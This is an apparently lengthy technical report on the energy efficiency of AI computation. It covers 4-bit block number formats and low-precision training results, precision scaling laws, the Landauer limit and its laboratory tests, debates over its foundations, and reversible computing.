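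| Chip | 8-bit speed (16-bit = 1) | 4-bit speed (16-bit = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 2 | – |
| NVIDIA B200 and GB200 | 2 | 4 |
| NVIDIA GB300 | 2 | 6 |
| Google TPU7x (Ironwood) | 2 | – |
| AWS Trainium3 | 4 | 4 |
| Tesla Dojo D1 | 1 | – |

Amazon's Trainium3 runs block-scaled 8-bit and 4-bit numbers at the same speed, so on that chip the step to four bits saves only memory and data movement. Tesla's Dojo gains no speed from FP8 either. By contrast, 4-bit arithmetic runs at six times the 16-bit speed on NVIDIA's GB300 and almost nine times on its Rubin. Ratios that high reflect neglect of the 16-bit format as much as the merits of the 4-bit one, so the simulated fourfold saving is a better guide to the benefit of using fewer bits.

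### How a 4-bit block format works

NVFP4 is NVIDIA's 4-bit format. Each number has one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one stored digit, which can represent only these magnitudes:

0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6

A model's weights don't fit this range, so the format stretches the range to fit the weights. Every block of 16 numbers shares a scale factor in FP8, and the whole grid of numbers shares another in FP32. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* sets the two scales from the largest magnitudes, using the fact that FP4 reaches 6 and this FP8 layout reaches 448:

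grid scale = largest magnitude in the grid ÷ (6 × 448)

block scale = largest magnitude in the block ÷ 6, rounded to an FP8 multiple of the grid scale

Suppose the largest magnitude in a grid is 4.2. The grid scale is 4.2 ÷ 2,688, or 0.0015625. One block has a largest magnitude of 0.93, so its ideal scale is 0.155, which is 99.2 times the grid scale. FP8 numbers between 64 and 128 are eight apart, so 99.2 becomes 96 and the block scale becomes 0.15. The chip divides each number by 0.15 and rounds it to the nearest FP4 value. For eight of the block's 16 numbers, the result is:

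| Original | Divided by 0.15 | Stored in FP4 | Recovered | Recovered if the largest maps to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.07 | −0.47 | −0.5 | −0.075 | −0.113 |
| 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.113 |
| 0.16 | 1.07 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.113 |
| −0.29 | −1.93 | −2 | −0.30 | −0.338 |
| 0.45 | 3.00 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.73 | 4.87 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.675 |
| −0.93 | −6.20 | −6 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

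The smallest number rounds to zero, and 0.73 loses 18% of its value because FP4 has no values between 4 and 6. The last column shows a remedy called Four Over Six, which also tries a scale that maps the block's largest number to 4, then keeps whichever scale fits better. Here the second scale increases the error for several small numbers but cuts the total squared error by 46%.

MXFP4, an older industry standard, uses blocks of 32 numbers and allows only powers of two as scales. If the largest number in a block is slightly above 3, the ideal scale is slightly above 0.5, and the chip has to round that up to 1. The number then rounds to 3, and the values 4 and 6 go unused throughout the block. NVFP4's finer scales avoid most of this waste, but *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* estimates that their extra circuitry adds 12.6% to the area of a matrix unit.

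### Rounding during training

Low-precision formats cause more problems in training than in running a finished model, because training adds up many small corrections, called gradients. If rounding pushes most of them in the same direction, the errors accumulate. NVIDIA's method therefore rounds each gradient at random to one of the two nearest values the format can represent, and the closer value is more likely. A scaled value of 4.87 becomes 6 with a probability of 43% and 4 with a probability of 57%, so the average is still 4.87. However, random rounding makes individual errors larger. A 1.2-billion-weight test model failed to train when NVIDIA applied random rounding to weights or to activations, the numbers that pass between layers, so the method uses ordinary rounding for both.

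Outliers cause a different problem, since one very large number gives its whole block a large scale, which rounds the other numbers in the block to zero. A Hadamard transform spreads the outlier across the block by replacing the numbers with sums and differences of one another. For example, it turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). Applying the same transform to both matrices in a multiplication leaves the exact product unchanged, so only the rounding errors differ.

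*Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the uneven spacing of FP4 values also introduces a bias. Numbers between 1.75 and 2.5 round to 2. If they are spread evenly over that interval, they average 2.125, so rounding shrinks them by 0.125 on average, and the shrinkage compounds from layer to layer. A format with evenly spaced values doesn't have this bias. In training runs at Ant Group, an evenly spaced 4-bit format combined with wider use of Hadamard transforms cut the loss gap to BF16 from 1.73% to 1.39% on a mixture-of-experts model with 124 billion weights.

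### Training experiments in four bits

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Researchers usually test a number format by comparing two training runs that differ only in precision and measuring the percentage by which the lower-precision format raises the loss. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* reports the longest such comparison, in which NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens twice, once in NVFP4 and once in FP8. The loss with NVFP4 was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher near the end, when training makes smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights.

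Despite the gap in loss, the two models had similar abilities. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The 4-bit model did better in mathematics and in languages other than English, but averaged 56.7% on coding, compared with 59.5% for the FP8 model. The coding difference, about 5% in relative terms, may be due to chance. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained models three times with the same method and found that coding scores varied by about 6% of their value. Loss varied by less than 0.1% between runs, so the loss gaps are real.

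Later work has reduced these gaps. *Quartet II* (2026) uses a less noisy way of keeping gradients unbiased and reports gaps of 1.26% and 1.44% on two small models, compared with 1.56% and 1.92% for NVIDIA's method. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) cuts the gap on a 1.3-billion-weight model from 0.94% to 0.59%, mainly by handling outliers better. Agrusa and colleagues combined several such techniques and tested them on longer runs. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compares six 4-bit methods on one model and finds gaps from 0.87% to 2.88%, although these come from a single final batch and are noisy. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) uses 4-bit arithmetic in parts of training that other methods keep at higher precision.

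*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest run, in which NVIDIA trained a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion weights, 55 billion of them active per token, on 20 trillion tokens.

| Study | Weights | Training tokens | Baseline | Final loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | FP8 | just over 1.5% |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | about 1.5% |
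| *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* | 1.3 billion | 60 billion | BF16 | 0.59% |
| *Full-Stack FP4* | 3 billion | 64 billion | BF16 | 0.84% |
| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* | 8 billion | 160 billion | BF16 | 0.87% at best |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion (3 billion active) | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.81% |
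| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion (55 billion active) | 20 trillion | BF16 branches | under 0.4% on average |

The last figure is not comparable with the others because NVIDIA did not train a second 550-billion-weight model in BF16. It took copies of the 4-bit model at three points in training, switched each to BF16 for 74 billion tokens and measured how much the loss improved. Those tokens are less than 0.4% of the full run, and the copies started with weights from 4-bit training. A model trained in BF16 from the beginning might have shown a larger improvement over the 4-bit model.

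The short runs also deserve less weight than the long ones. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of methods kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker methods often looked better early. Two of the smallest gaps in the table come from runs of 60 and 64 billion tokens.

### Operations that still need more bits

None of the long runs used four bits throughout. When Agrusa and colleagues put every layer of their 8-billion-weight model into NVFP4, training broke down after 300 billion tokens, even with their best method. Training was stable when they kept the last 15% of the network in BF16. NVIDIA had found the same in 2025 and traced the problem to the final layers, whose gradients need more range and precision than FP4 offers.

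*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), on a 120-billion-weight model that NVIDIA trained on 25 trillion tokens, lists the precision of each part:

| Part of the model | Format |
|---|---|
| Most layers | NVFP4 |
| Final 15% of the network | BF16 |
| Input and output layers of attention, which relates each token to earlier ones | BF16 |
| Embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers | BF16 |
| Output of Mamba layers, a cheaper alternative to attention | 8-bit block format |

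NVIDIA's 2025 method also uses FP32 for the running totals of matrix multiplications, the master copy of the weights, and the optimizer's records of past gradients. The master copy is needed because a single update to a weight is usually much smaller than the gap between adjacent FP4 values, so rounding would erase it.

Even with these protections, the 120-billion-weight model showed some damage. By the end of training, 7% of its weights had gradients of exactly zero. In tests, a smaller model had about three times as many zero gradients in NVFP4 as in BF16, because the shorter format rounds very small gradients to zero. When NVIDIA switched a copy of the large model to an 8-bit format after 19 trillion tokens, its loss improved but its scores on practical tasks did not.

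*Full-Stack FP4* suggests that some of the exceptions are unnecessary. It uses four bits for attention and the optimizer as well, with a gap of only 0.84%. However, its run ended at 64 billion tokens, long before the point where Agrusa and colleagues' fully 4-bit model failed, so it cannot show that the method is stable over trillions of tokens.

The exceptions are expensive. At the energies that Wang and colleagues simulated, a run with 85% of its operations in FP4 and 15% in BF16 uses an average of

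0.85 × 0.45 + 0.15 × 1.80 ≈ 0.65 picojoules per operation

The BF16 operations use 41% of that energy. The run cuts energy use by a factor of 2.8 compared with pure BF16, rather than the nominal four, and attention calculations outside these layers reduce the saving further.

### Running finished models in four bits

Finished models tolerate four bits better than models in training, because errors don't accumulate from one training step to the next. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares NVIDIA's BF16 model with the released NVFP4 version. Over 13 of the benchmarks, the 4-bit version scored 0.2 percentage points lower on average. The largest drop was on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, where accuracy fell from 24.4% to 22.1%. On GDPval, a test of professional tasks, the 4-bit version scored 1.9 points higher, so much of the variation is probably noise. The two versions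 also wrote answers of similar length, which matters because generating many more tokens would have offset part of the energy savings.

The released 4-bit models also mix precisions. According to Wang and colleagues, the published Nemotron 3 Ultra model uses NVFP4 for most of its experts, BF16 for attention, and FP8 for the KV cache and several other parts.

### One and two bits

Accuracy falls quickly below four bits. For integer formats, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) show in *INT v.s. FP* that each added bit improves accuracy by about 6 decibels, so each bit removed doubles the typical rounding error. Going from four bits to two would therefore quadruple the error while halving the data.

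Ternary models restrict each weight to −1, 0 or 1, or 1.58 bits (log₂ 3) per weight. Multiplying by such a weight requires only adding, subtracting or skipping a number. *TernaryLM* (2026) trains the same 132-million-weight model in ternary form and in FP32. The ternary version has a perplexity of 58.4, compared with 28.3 for the FP32 version. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word, so lower is better. This is an extreme case, since the model was trained on only 12.9 million tokens of text.

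One-bit weights also make small models considerably worse. *Rethinking 1-bit Optimization Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) converts an already trained model with 135 million weights to one bit, using 20 billion tokens of further training. The model's perplexity worsens by 10 points, and its accuracy falls by 6.3%, to about the level of older full-precision models of similar size.

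*Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026) cites several larger ternary models, including Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 2B4T, with 2 billion weights, and DeepGrove's Maple, with 20 billion. But only BitNet's weights are ternary, and its activations stay in eight bits. Ternary weights save a lot of energy when a chip serves few users, because reading weights then uses most of the energy, but they save much less in training.

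### Scaling laws for precision

Researchers have tried to find the best number of bits by fitting formulas to many small training runs. The standard formula for loss has N weights, D training tokens and a floor E that no amount of either can remove:

loss = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β + E

In *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), Kumar and colleagues replaced N with an effective number of weights that shrinks as the number of bits P falls. For the weights alone, it has the form

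effective N = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

where γ measures how sensitive the model is. A model with fewer bits per weight then behaves like a smaller model, and the question becomes whether the savings can pay for enough extra weights. Four 4-bit weights take the same memory as one 16-bit weight, so four bits win if each weight keeps more than a quarter of its value. Going on to two bits pays only if a 2-bit weight is worth more than half a 4-bit one.

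According to *ParetoQ* (2025), two earlier studies, one by Kumar and colleagues, placed the best compromise at four or six bits. With better training methods for each bit width, *ParetoQ* finds that ternary, 2-bit and 3-bit weights perform about equally well and often beat 4-bit weights, while 1-bit weights lose too much accuracy. *QuEST* (2025) reduces the precision of both weights and activations and trains stably even at one bit each, but four bits is still best under its fitted law for models trained on enough data. This difference suggests that weights can go below four bits more easily than activations can.

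*Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that Kumar and colleagues' formula fits low-bit floating-point training badly because it omits block size and how a format divides its bits between exponent and mantissa. Under the paper's own law, the best precision rises with the computing budget, and beyond some amount of data, further training at low precision makes a model worse.

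Larger runs give little support to the second prediction at four bits, since NVIDIA trained on 25 trillion tokens without reaching such a point. Zhao and colleagues found that the gap between 4-bit and BF16 training narrowed as computation grew, though only on models of up to 324 million weights. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026), a theoretical study of simpler models, may reconcile these findings. It concludes that the effect of low precision depends on which step of training does the rounding. Low precision need not put a floor under the loss if the model and the length of training grow together, but for some rounding steps the loss falls more slowly with added computation. No formula has settled the matter, and *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) says that low-precision scaling is still understood mostly empirically.

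### What a 4-bit operation is worth

NVIDIA's comparison of its two 4-bit formats gives a rough price for a loss gap. On the 8-billion-weight model, MXFP4 ended with a gap of about 2.5% and NVFP4 with about 1.5%. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to catch up. If one percentage point of loss always costs 36% more training, a gap of g points multiplies the operations needed by 1.36^g. The value of one operation in a mostly 4-bit run, compared with one in BF16, is the inverse:

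| Loss gap | Extra training to close it | Value of an operation (BF16 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (NVIDIA, 8 billion weights) | 59% | 0.63 |
| 1.2% (Agrusa and colleagues, 8 billion) | 45% | 0.69 |
| 0.81% (Agrusa and colleagues, 30 billion) | 28% | 0.78 |
| 0.4% (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*) | 13% | 0.88 |

These values are probably too high, especially the last one. Loss falls more slowly the longer a model trains, so closing a given gap in loss takes more additional training after 20 trillion tokens than after one trillion. On the other hand, task scores barely differ between 4-bit and higher-precision models, and by that measure a 4-bit operation is worth nearly as much as a higher-precision one.

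Multiplying the 2.8-fold energy saving by these values gives 1.7 to 2.4 times as much training progress per joule of arithmetic as BF16. The advantage over FP8, which many developers already use, is much smaller. At the simulated energies, FP8 arithmetic uses only about 1.4 times as much energy as a mostly 4-bit run. A loss gap of 1.5% would more than cancel that saving, while a gap of 0.4% would leave about a fifth more progress per joule than FP8.

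Developers can close much of the gap by doing a small share of the computation in higher precision. For its 12-billion-weight model, NVIDIA switched only the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, to BF16 for the last 18% of training. This put about 6% of all computation into higher precision and reduced the gap from 1.5% to 0.5%.

### A one-time gain or a continuing one

Shorter formats are arguably a one-time gain because little room remains to shorten them. The peak figures for chips that support FP4 already include the fourfold gain over 16-bit formats. Only two halvings remain, to 2 bits and then 1, and each would at most double that gain. The first would also multiply the rounding error by four and the second by two, while the accumulator would use a growing share of the energy.

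The opposing argument is that developers have not yet captured the full gain. Moving the remaining 15% of layers from BF16 to FP4 would cut the energy in the example above from 0.65 to 0.45 picojoules, a factor of 1.45. If the 13.9% saving from a shorter accumulator carried over to 4-bit units, it would cut energy by a further factor of 1.16, for a total of about 1.7. Better formats could also make each operation more useful. Zhao and colleagues recommend that future chips support evenly spaced 4-bit values, and Chen and colleagues found that 4-bit integers can be more accurate than NVFP4 after a Hadamard transform.

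However, more accurate formats can take more energy per operation, which offsets part of their benefit. *Adaptive Block-Scaled Data Types* (2026) proposes one whose arithmetic unit does 25% fewer operations per joule than a plain NVFP4 unit. The paper argues that the penalty would be much smaller on a GPU, which already has circuits for several formats. Wang and colleagues' design supports this, since adding NVFP4 to an array that already handled FP8 and FP4 raised its power by only 7.3%.

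On balance, the view that lower precision gives a one-time gain is right about peak FLOP/J. The unfinished work at four bits could plausibly add a factor of up to 1.7 in training, which is less than the next halving of precision would offer in theory. Two-bit weights are a realistic next step for serving models and would nearly halve the energy spent on reading weights. Two-bit training would have to represent activations and gradients with a quarter as many values as FP4 has, and the final layers of large models do not yet train reliably even in four bits.

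## The thermodynamic minimum

Number formats cannot get shorter than one bit, but chips could still use much less energy per bit. Any computer that erases a bit of information at room temperature must release at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, a thermodynamic minimum known as the Landauer limit. An FP16 operation in the H100's matrix units takes about 180 million times as much energy. The achievable improvement is much smaller than that, because each operation erases many bits and a chip must also be reliable and fast.

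### Why erasing a bit releases heat

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed the limit in 1961. It follows from counting the states a system could be in. If there are W equally likely states, the system's entropy is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A memory cell that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 therefore has an entropy of k ln 2. Resetting it to 0, whatever it held before, leaves only one possible state, so its entropy falls to k ln 1, which is zero.

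The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall on average, so the cell's surroundings must gain at least the k ln 2 that the cell loses. Surroundings at temperature T gain an entropy of Q ÷ T when they absorb heat Q. Therefore

Q ÷ T ≥ k ln 2, or Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, the minimum energy to erase one bit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. The minimum is 24% higher in a chip running at 100°C.

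Some logic gates erase information too. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. Unless the circuit keeps the inputs, the information about which pair it was is lost. A NOT gate erases nothing, because its input is always the opposite of its output.

*Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Bennett, 2011) explains why no mechanism can get around this minimum. Under the laws of motion, two different states of an isolated system never evolve into the same state. So when two states of a memory merge, the difference between them must persist elsewhere, usually in the random motion of nearby atoms, which is heat.

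Bennett argues that erasing a bit takes kT ln 2 of work even when the calculation's inputs determine its value, because a device able to reset either value must at some point remove the barrier between the two. The bit then spreads over both states, like a gas leaking into the empty half of a container, and pushing it back takes work. A computer can avoid this only by using information it already holds about the bit to undo it, which is the idea behind reversible computing.

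### Laboratory tests

The heat from a single erasure is too small to measure with a thermometer, and the limit went untested for about fifty years. In the first direct test, published in 2012, researchers calculated the heat by tracking one particle's movements. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes the experiment in full.

Their memory was a silica bead, two micrometers across, in water. A laser beam switching rapidly between two points a micrometer apart created two traps, and the bead represented a 0 in the left trap and a 1 in the right one. At high laser power, the barrier between the traps was above 8 kT, and the bead hopped across by itself only about once in 3,000 seconds. To erase the bit, the researchers lowered the barrier to 2.2 kT, moved the water cell so that drag pushed the bead to the left, and raised the barrier again. They repeated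 each version of the procedure a few hundred times, giving equal weight to runs that started on the left and on the right, and used the drag force and the bead's velocity to calculate the heat released.

Slower erasures released less heat. The average heat followed A + B ÷ τ, where τ is the duration of the erasure, and the best fit gave A = 0.72 kT, close to the predicted limit of 0.693 kT. Individual averages were uncertain by about 0.15 kT. The force put the bead in the correct trap in roughly 95% of runs, and the average includes only those runs. The heat from raising and lowering the barrier was estimated by simulation at about a tenth of the limit.

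*High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer, 2014) dealt with most of these weaknesses. A camera tracked a 200-nanometer fluorescent particle, and every ten milliseconds a computer applied voltages that pushed the particle as if it were in one of two traps separated by a 13 kT barrier. The higher barrier made the erasure complete. The work required for erasure, extrapolated to infinitely slow operation, was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT.

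The same researchers ran a control in which they raised and lowered the barrier but did not tilt the traps. The particle could then end on either side, so nothing was erased. The control took 0.05 kT of energy, which is evidence that handling a bit can take less than kT ln 2 if the handling doesn't erase it. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) cites similar evidence from electronics, where researchers moved charge across a resistor and lost much less than kT ln 2 as long as they erased no information.

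The limit applies only to the average, so single runs can fall below it, and some draw heat from the water. Tests on other kinds of memory agree with the limit. *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature* (2016) reports good agreement for a micromechanical system and describes an earlier test on nanomagnets with a compatible result.

These figures exclude the energy used by the equipment. A laser running at 15 milliwatts for a 40-second erasure delivers 0.6 joules of light, about 2 × 10²⁰ times the heat the experiment was designed to measure. The tests confirm how much heat the memory releases, but they do not measure the total for a working computer.

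### Norton's objections

The 2025 review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* describes the principle as widely accepted, although some physicists question whether it holds for systems small enough for quantum effects to matter. The principle's most persistent critic is John Norton, a philosopher of physics at the University of Pittsburgh.

Norton (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, argues among other things that the proofs are circular, because every sound proof assumes the second law or something equivalent and so only restates existing thermodynamics. Bennett largely concedes this and defends the principle as a useful consequence of the second law. The concession barely weakens the principle as a limit on chips, since neither side expects chips to break the second law.

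Norton (2011), in *Waiting for Landauer*, also denies that erasure has to merge two states into one. He argues that a stored bit is always in one state or the other, so erasing it only requires moving it. Ladyman and Robertson (2014) reply in *Going Round in Circles* that the same procedure has to work for both values. Someone who knows that the particle storing the bit is on the wrong side of its box can turn the box around without dissipating energy. But a device that turns the box only when necessary must hold a record of where the particle was, and that record then needs erasing. This reply seems right for chips, where a gate must handle every combination of inputs in the same way.

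The objection with the largest practical consequences concerns fluctuations, the random jostling caused by heat. A process that wastes almost no energy is almost perfectly balanced, so jostling can push it backward nearly as easily as forward. Myrvold and Norton (2023), in *On Norton's "…Shook…" and Myrvold's "Shakin'…"*, state the result as a formula for the odds that a step finishes and is not thrown back to its start:

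P(finished) ÷ P(back at the start) = e^(ΔS ÷ k)

where ΔS is the total entropy the step creates. Odds of 20 to 1 require k ln 20, or about 3k, which at room temperature means 3 kT of heat, more than four times the Landauer limit. The cost applies to every step, whether or not the step erases anything. If Norton is right, reversible computing cannot bring the energy per step down to zero.

Ladyman and Robertson object that an outside force, not fluctuations, drives a computer from one step to the next. They add that nothing in Norton's argument is specific to small systems, so it would also rule out nearly reversible processes in large machines, which standard thermodynamics allows. But they do not dismiss the worry about fluctuations in microscopic devices.

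Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, gives a proof that accounts for fluctuations and does not assume that reversible processes exist. If one procedure takes n distinguishable states to the same final state, the entropy it creates, averaged over the n starting states, is at least k ln n, which for two states is Landauer's figure. Myrvold also argues that a slow enough process can come arbitrarily close to reversible, however large the fluctuations, because the result concerns averages.

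Myrvold and Norton then concluded together that their results are compatible. Myrvold's analysis covers the memory and the heat reservoir around it, while Norton's also covers the machinery that drives the changes. A data center has to power that machinery too, so Norton's analysis is more relevant to electricity use. But the dissipation he calculates depends on the number of steps, and one clock signal can drive very many gates in a single step. If that dissipation can be divided among the gates, it becomes negligible for each of them. None of the experiments above measured the entropy created by the driving equipment, so they cannot settle the question. The dispute changes little for ordinary chips, because fluctuations can only raise the minimum above Landauer's figure.

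### From erased bits to operations

Converting the limit to FLOP/J requires estimating how many bits one operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note that its publisher calls rough, considers an operation that takes two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, erasing at least eight bits. The note adds a little for intermediate steps and rounds to ten, which gives 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J. It puts current chips at 10¹³ FLOP/J, about 6.5 orders of magnitude below the limit. That figure for current chips was high for 8-bit arithmetic when the note appeared, but it fits Rubin, which reaches 9.7 × 10¹² FLOP/J in FP8 at its lower power setting.

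At this limit, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 3 million joules, or less than one kilowatt-hour.

An ordinary multiplier erases far more than ten bits. The 4-bit integer design that Ho and colleagues use has 16 AND gates, eight full adders, which add three bits, and four half adders, which add two. A full adder takes five simple gates and a half adder two, for a total of

16 + (8 × 5) + (4 × 2) = 64 gates

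The same layout for 8-bit integers has 64 AND gates, 48 full adders and eight half adders, which together contain 320 gates. Each gate's output overwrites its previous result, so one multiplication erases up to 320 bits, and the limit drops to about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/J.

FP8's usual layout has only four significant digits, so the 64-gate multiplier is enough. Adding the product to a running total requires a 32-bit adder, which takes about 160 more gates. That makes 224 gates for one multiplication and one addition, or 112 per operation, not counting the circuits that handle exponents and line up the digits. The limit is then about 3.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/J.

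Norton points out that every erasure procedure proposed for a memory with two equivalent states adds the full k ln 2 of entropy to the surroundings, whatever the odds of finding a 0 or a 1. On that view, each of these erasures counts as a full bit, even when the data is predictable. With random inputs, for example, the output of an AND gate is 1 only a quarter of the time, so it carries 0.81 bits of information, but erasing it would still add k ln 2.

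Forethought's figure of ten bits per operation would be about right for a circuit that undid its intermediate results without erasing them, but even then it would not be a strict minimum. In a matrix multiplication, the chip keeps both inputs for reuse, so after adding their product to a running total it could reverse the addition by subtracting the product again. Bennett lists this kind of addition among the logically reversible operations. It loses information only when the result is rounded. Ten bits is therefore a guess between the hundred or more that ordinary logic erases per operation and the almost none that fully reversible logic could erase.

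### Reliability and speed

A switch that worked at the Landauer limit would be too unreliable to be useful. The chance that heat carries a bit over an energy barrier E is roughly e^(−E ÷ kT) at each opportunity, which is one in two for a barrier of kT ln 2. A higher barrier makes these errors much rarer. In the 2012 experiment, raising the barrier from 2.2 kT to a little over 8 kT lengthened the average time between the bead's hops from about ten seconds to 3,000.

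A chip needs much better odds because it has so many opportunities for error. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second, which gives about 1.5 × 10²⁰ opportunities each second. Limiting errors to one per second requires a barrier of ln(1.5 × 10²⁰) kT, or about 46 kT. Limiting them to one every five years requires 65 kT, roughly 94 times the Landauer limit. The barrier grows with the logarithm of the odds, so making the chip a billion times more reliable adds only 21 kT. This simple estimate falls within the range of earlier studies that Ho and colleagues cite, from 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per switch, or 7 to 145 kT.

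| Basis of the limit at 300 kelvin | Bits or gates per operation | Energy for each | FLOP/J | Factor above 10¹³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's assumption | 10 | kT ln 2 | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 3.5 million |
| FP8, ordinary gates | 112 | kT ln 2 | 3.1 × 10¹⁸ | 310,000 |
| 8-bit integer multiplier, ordinary gates | 320 | kT ln 2 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 110,000 |
| FP8, reliable gates | 112 | 65 kT | 3.3 × 10¹⁶ | 3,300 |
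| 8-bit integer multiplier, reliable gates | 320 | 65 kT | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1,200 |

Accounting for reliability and ordinary gates removes about three of Forethought's 6.5 orders of magnitude. The last two rows are still rough. They overstate the energy by assuming that every gate switches in every operation, and understate it by leaving out the wires and the several transistors inside each gate.

Raising and lowering a high energy barrier can dissipate less energy than the barrier's height. Jun and colleagues raised and lowered a 13 kT barrier and lost only 0.71 kT, because they changed it slowly enough to recover the rest. Ordinary CMOS gates discharge abruptly and turn nearly all the stored energy into heat. The 65 kT is therefore the energy that circuits that switch abruptly must dissipate to be reliable, and slower circuits could in principle dissipate less.

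Speed has its own price. The fit from Jun and colleagues is

work ÷ kT ≈ 0.71 + 1.39 × (τ₀ ÷ τ)

where τ is the time allowed for the erasure and τ₀ is the time the particle takes to drift between the traps, about 15 seconds. Finishing in τ₀ takes 2.1 kT, three times the limit, while taking ten times as long brings the work down to 0.85 kT. Electrons in a transistor move billions of times faster than a bead in water, so the 15 seconds do not carry over to chips. The shape of the trade-off does: halving the time doubles the excess.

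### Cooling

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so a colder computer has a lower one. At 4 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium, it is 3.8 × 10⁻²³ joules, 75 times lower than at room temperature. But the heat still has to leave the building, and moving it from a cold place to a warm one takes work. For heat Q removed at temperature T(cold) and released at T(room), even a perfect refrigerator needs

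work = Q × (T(room) − T(cold)) ÷ T(cold)

The heat Q plus the work an ideal refrigerator needs to remove it equals Q × T(room) ÷ T(cold). The minimum Q is kT(cold) ln 2, so the cold temperature cancels and the total is kT(room) ln 2, the same as the limit without refrigeration. Real refrigerators need more work, so the total is higher. The energy needed for reliability is also a multiple of kT, so the cold temperature cancels there too.

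Present chips operate so far above the limit that the cancellation does not strictly apply to them. Cooling reduces leakage, which could let designers lower the voltage. At 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, even a perfect refrigerator raises total energy use to 3.9 times the chip's own consumption, so cooling saves energy only if it cuts that consumption by more than a factor of 3.9. A computer somewhere already cold, such as deep space, would have the lower limit without using energy for refrigeration.

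### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit does not apply to a computation that erases nothing. In 1973, Bennett showed that any computation can take this form if the computer keeps a copy of the input. Such a computation can be built from gates that never map two different inputs to the same output. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it becomes the AND of the other two. Because the first two bits are unchanged, applying the gate again restores the original state.

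A computation built from such gates fills the memory with intermediate results, and erasing them would release the heat that the gates avoid. In Bennett's solution, the computer runs the program forward and saves every intermediate result, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the program backward, which restores the memory that held those results to its blank state. Copying into blank memory is also reversible. Only the input and the answer remain, and even if the computer later erased 10¹³ bits of them, the minimum heat would be 3 × 10⁻⁸ joules.

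The method takes about twice as many steps and a great deal of memory. Saving the state of the computation only at intervals reduces the memory but adds work, because the computer must recreate earlier states in order to undo later ones. Suppose a program consists of 1,024 equal segments. To cross a block of segments, the computer works forward through its parts and then undoes all of them except the last, and it can treat each part as a smaller block in the same way:

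| Method | Segments computed | States stored at once |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computation | 1,024 | 1 |
| Save all states, then undo | 2,047 | 1,024 |
| 32 blocks of 32 segments | 3,969 | 63 |
| Repeated halving, ten levels | 59,049 | 11 |

Clearing the temporary results inside each segment roughly doubles the work in the last three rows. With 32 blocks of 32, the computer therefore does almost eight times the ordinary amount of work, so it saves energy only if each reversible operation releases less than about an eighth as much heat as an ordinary one.

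Bennett describes several kinds of machine that could run such programs. In a ballistic computer, idealized billiard balls collide without friction and their paths carry out the calculation. This computer uses no energy but cannot tolerate outside disturbance. In a more realistic design, an external clock moves the system slowly through its steps, and the heat produced per step is proportional to the speed. Bennett's example from nature is the copying of DNA into RNA, which cells carry out through nearly reversible chemical reactions.

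Norton disputes Bennett's best-known model, the Brownian computer, in which thermal jostling alone moves the machine back and forth along its computational path until it falls into an energy trap at the end. Norton compares this wandering to a gas expanding freely into a vacuum, which releases no heat but is a standard example of an irreversible process. He argues that Bennett should have tracked entropy instead of energy.

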